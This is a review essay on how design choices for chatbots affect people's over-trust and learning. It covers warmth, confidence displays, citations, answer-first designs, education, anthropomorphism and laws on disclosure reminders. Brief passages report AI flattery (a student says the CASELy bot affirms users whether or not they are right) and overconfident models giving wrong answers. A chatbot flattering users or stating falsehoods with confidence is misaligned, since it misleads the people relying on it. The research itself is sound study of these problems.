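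Nearly all the persuasion experiments also involve one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas a patient may take months to trust a therapist. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks, while researchers varied how strongly it tried to form a relationship. *Tailored to you* (2026), discussing what appears to be the same trial, reports effects on attachment and says that personalisation made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool. This doesn't establish whether they also became more willing to believe it. *Talk2AI* (2026), a public dataset of persuasive conversations with 770 Italians over four sessions, may help to answer that question because it includes measures of trust and persuasion.

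An AI's influence can also fade with time. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants retained 36–42% of their original change in opinion a month after their conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was still more persuasive than human experts at follow-up, but only about 14% of its effect remained. The effects of debunking may last longer. Costello and colleagues report that the effect in one of their earlier experiments had not faded substantially after two months. However, someone who talks to the same chatbot every day may hear its arguments again before their effect fades.

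## Can design reduce over-trust without reducing learning?

Designers can change how a chatbot writes, what appears beside its answers and what users have to do before they get one. Any such change should lead people to accept fewer wrong answers while still accepting right ones. If it made people distrust every answer, they would avoid being misled but learn nothing from the chatbot. Accepting a right answer is only a proxy for learning, but researchers who test these designs rarely question people again later.

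### A less friendly chatbot

If a warm manner makes people less cautious, a plainer one might restore their caution. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) lists ways to make a system sound less human. One set of rules from 2022 prohibited a system from pretending to have a body or building a relationship with the user, but its developers did not measure how human the system seemed or whether the rules prevented harm. Replacing "I" with "the system" had no general effect on trust in Cohn and colleagues' experiments.

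Yazan and colleagues compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were 2.1 times as high if it was warm. When it was right, they were 1.9 times as high, although this increase just missed statistical significance. A neutral style therefore seems to make people more reluctant to accept any answer, without making them much better at spotting errors.

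The value of that reluctance depends on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose a user accepts 50% of a neutral chatbot's wrong answers and 80% of its right ones. At the odds above, the user would accept about 67% and 89% from a warm chatbot. If half the answers are wrong, as in the experiment, the neutral style leads the user to accept 86 fewer wrong answers and 43 fewer right ones per 1,000 answers. If the chatbot is right nine times in ten, the user accepts 17 fewer wrong answers and 77 fewer right ones.

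A colder chatbot might have a larger effect, because people rated even the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 for warmth. Accuracy is a better reason to avoid constant warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate, so a plainer model might make fewer mistakes.

### Showing how sure the AI is

A confidence display is meant to make people doubt some answers more than others. If it works, people should get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just trust every answer less.

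In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 graduates in the United States eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no sign of the model's confidence. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on words the model was unsure of. In the table, a higher d′ means better judgement of the advice, and a lower c means more readiness to accept it.

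| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence display | 83% | 52% | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Shading on uncertain words | 89% | 57% | 1.0 | −0.7 |

None of the displays reduced acceptance of wrong answers. Shading raised overall acceptance from 67% to 73%, which was the only reliable change in acceptance. The differences in d′ could easily be due to chance. Scoring each step made people less likely to search the web (on 25% of questions, compared with 34%), perhaps because they felt the answers had already been checked.

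The scores may have been too poor to help, because Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the kind that current methods produce, which are often overconfident about wrong answers. Shading has a further problem, because it reflects how likely each word was, not how likely the claim is to be true. It can mark a word as uncertain only because "big" would have fit as well as "large", and it can show no uncertainty in a false sentence if every word was likely.

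Explaining the AI's uncertainty may not help either. In an experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly less confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was low. But those who also got an explanation of the uncertainty were no more or less confident than the others, and they reported relying on the AI just as much.

Wording seems more promising. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. This is a problem for proposals to remove the word "I" from chatbots, because the humanlike phrase made the warning stronger. Even so, according to Yazan and colleagues, participants in that experiment who had AI answers did worse overall than those without AI, although both groups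 could search the web.

### The Epistemic Confidence Index

Yirmiya and Fonagy propose an Epistemic Confidence Index for AI used in therapy. It would mark each output as high, medium or low confidence, with a number or a colour, so that patients pause to consider what they read. They hope it would help patients tolerate uncertainty instead of treating the AI's words as fact. They have not built or tested it.

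The index would need confidence scores that match accuracy. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them right, and marks 600 as high confidence. If 95% of those 600 are right, a user who trusts them all without checking accepts 30 errors. If the marks have nothing to do with accuracy, only 80% are right and the same user accepts 120 errors. The user would probably also be less careful than before, because they had been told these answers were safe.

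The scores have to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as match accuracy on average. An index that gave every answer an 80% rating would match this chatbot's record perfectly, but it would not help anyone decide which answers to check.

Language models have often failed at this. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) summarises earlier research in which English-language models were less accurate when they sounded certain. Jaidka and Cai attribute part of the problem to standard tests that reward a confident guess over an admission of doubt, but also cite work showing that models can learn to hedge when they are likely to be wrong. Newer models may therefore do better. However, the single score in the medical experiment, the closest thing so far to a test of the index, did not help.

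Many statements made in therapy have no agreed right answer to check a score against. Researchers can measure how often a chatbot is right about a drug's side effects, but they can't easily do that for a remark that someone leaves jobs to avoid rejection. Yirmiya and Fonagy also want the index to reflect ethical standards, but a statement can be probably true and still harm a particular patient, so one rating would have to represent both accuracy and ethics.

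### Sources that few people open

Links to sources let people check a chatbot's answer instead of simply trusting it, but they help only if people open them and can judge what they find. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the sources barely support the claim. Readers may assume that someone has already checked a cited claim.

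In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 82 of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites on all six questions, while 63 never did. Visiting websites was not reliably linked to accuracy. People who consulted another AI were more accurate when the chatbot was right, but not reliably more accurate when it was wrong. Checking with a second AI may have made them more confident in correct answers without helping them notice errors.

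Checking was difficult in this study because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict and used a common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer. Participants also chose whether to check, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't. But searching can do harm in other settings too. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and others in which looking up a story online made people 18–22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true.

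### Answering before the AI does

People who have already worked out an answer can compare it with the AI's. Jaidka and Cai cite research in which asking people to answer first, or delaying the AI's recommendation, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though people liked these designs less.

People who answer first may then cling to their own answers, as they often did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. Answering first could also waste a beginner's time, since someone who knows nothing about a drug interaction can only guess.

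Jaidka and Cai suggest applying such delays selectively, for instance when a question is important or a user has accepted several answers in a row without checking. A chatbot might ask users how confident they are before they copy an answer, and let them skip that question. Most of the measures they suggest for judging these proposals, such as how often people click on sources, would not show whether users had become better at rejecting wrong answers.

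### A chatbot that only asks questions

*Trust by Design* (Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) takes a more drastic approach with CASELy, a chatbot that gives no advice in conversation. It is meant to help students reflect on their emotions and relationships. A student first writes about an imagined situation at university, and the system scores the response on five social and emotional skills. The chatbot then asks one open question at a time, based only on what the student has written, and finishes with a summary in the student's own terms.

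CASELy's dialogue contains no advice, so users can't get good or bad advice from it. This design avoids the problem of judging answers without solving it. That may suit a student who is thinking through a quarrel, but it doesn't help one who needs to know a safe dose of paracetamol. The system does make some suggestions outside the dialogue, since the earlier feedback includes exercises to try.

The evidence comes from four software engineering students, three of whom had the dialogue. The students used the system for about 15 minutes, then filled in a questionnaire and gave interviews. On a scale from −3 to 3, the three who had the dialogue rated their experience at 1.5 on average and the fourth rated it at 0, a gap that one person's mood could explain. Hassan and colleagues did not measure reliance, accuracy or learning.

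The interviews do not clearly support the researchers' conclusion that the design calibrates trust. One student said, "It's a bot, but you're talking with someone real," which the researchers count as a sign that users recognised the system's limits. Another said the bot tells you that you think correctly whether or not you do. The researchers present this as evidence that the bot responds honestly and without flattery, but it sounds more like a complaint about flattery.

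### Teaching people how models work

Teaching could help people become suspicious of the right things. Chen and colleagues' video helped people become suspicious of contradictory answers, although it did not reduce reliance overall.

Yazan and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with a list of AI terms. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of answering correctly were about 1.5 times as high for people one standard deviation above average in familiarity as for people at the average. For example, someone with a 30% chance of answering correctly would have about a 39% chance with that extra knowledge. When the chatbot was right, knowing more made no reliable difference. General distrust of chatbots also helped people when the chatbot was wrong, but it hurt them when the chatbot was right.

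Of these findings, this one comes closest to passing both tests. However, people who knew more about AI were not reliably less likely to agree with a wrong answer, so they may mainly have been better at choosing among the alternatives once they had rejected it. The study also measured knowledge without teaching it. People who know more about AI may differ in other ways, so a short course might not give a beginner the same advantage.

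### Should chatbots sound less human?

Some researchers object to treating a humanlike impression of AI as a mistake. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) argue that companies and regulators assume people who have long or personal exchanges with an AI are confused, without showing that they are. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users, many of whom protested. Bye and Kuhlmann say critics took these protests as proof of unhealthy dependence instead of asking what people had lost.

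Bye and Kuhlmann are especially concerned about neurodivergent people, such as autistic people. Some report that they think more easily with an AI because they don't have to watch its face, guess at hidden meanings or disguise how they communicate. A chatbot also doesn't tire of long discussions. If designers shorten conversations and discourage attachment, these users may lose something that helps them. If they then stop using the chatbot, designers could mistake their absence for evidence that nobody needed that help.

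Bye and Kuhlmann acknowledge that manufactured intimacy can harm people, but they object that institutions consider the harm of seeing too much in a machine and not the harm of wrongly dismissing someone's experience. They are right that users are often the best judges of whether a conversation helped them think, but users are much worse at judging whether they have accepted a false claim, since they would not have accepted it if they knew it was false. A designer could therefore respect what people say about their experience and still test whether the chatbot misleads them about medicine.

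Yirmiya and Fonagy cite research in which users often saw language models as more intelligent, impartial and truthful than human sources, and warn that patients may trust an AI as they would a calculator. A neutral tone could strengthen those impressions and even make a chatbot more believable. On trivia questions, though, people believed the warm chatbot more. They might believe a neutral one more on political or financial questions, where impartiality matters more, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

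### Disclosure rules and reminders

Current rules rely heavily on telling people that a chatbot is not human. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires this disclosure wherever a reasonable person could be misled. When the operator knows the user is a minor, the chatbot must also repeat the reminder and suggest a break at least every three hours. New York requires regular reminders for adults too.

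The European Union's requirement is more general. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers since 2 August 2026 to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. It doesn't require periodic reminders. China has gone beyond disclosure. According to Bye and Kuhlmann, its 2026 rules on humanlike AI services prohibit companies from engineering emotional dependence, and major platforms have responded by removing companion features.

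There is little evidence that periodically reminding people they're talking to a chatbot works. In an opinion article described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo point out that people in relationships with chatbots generally know this and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone, or in the worst case encourage suicidal thoughts. They don't oppose all reminders, but want research on when to send them and when to pause them.

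Knowing the facts about a chatbot may also do little to change the impression it gives, just as someone can know that a cloud has no face and still see one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares a chatbot's fluent language to a pattern that looks like a face.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia are more hopeful. In *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, they suggest that reminders within the chat could help, partly because some users don't realise that chatbots aren't real. Those users would learn something from a reminder, but most adults probably wouldn't. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5% of the people who had seen no AI label remembered seeing one.

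Neither side has tested whether repeated reminders change which answers people accept. People's attachment to a chatbot need not determine whether they believe it, and someone could become less attached and still accept all its answers about vaccines.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding a disclosure of the chatbot's goal, modelled on European rules that make political advertisers name their sponsors. In their experiment, this weakened the chatbot's influence and made people argue back more. But the chatbot argued from facts and evidence, and they did not compare true claims with false ones, so people may have resisted sound arguments as much as misleading ones. The disclosure also depends on companies describing their chatbots' instructions truthfully, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want it to be binding and open to audit.
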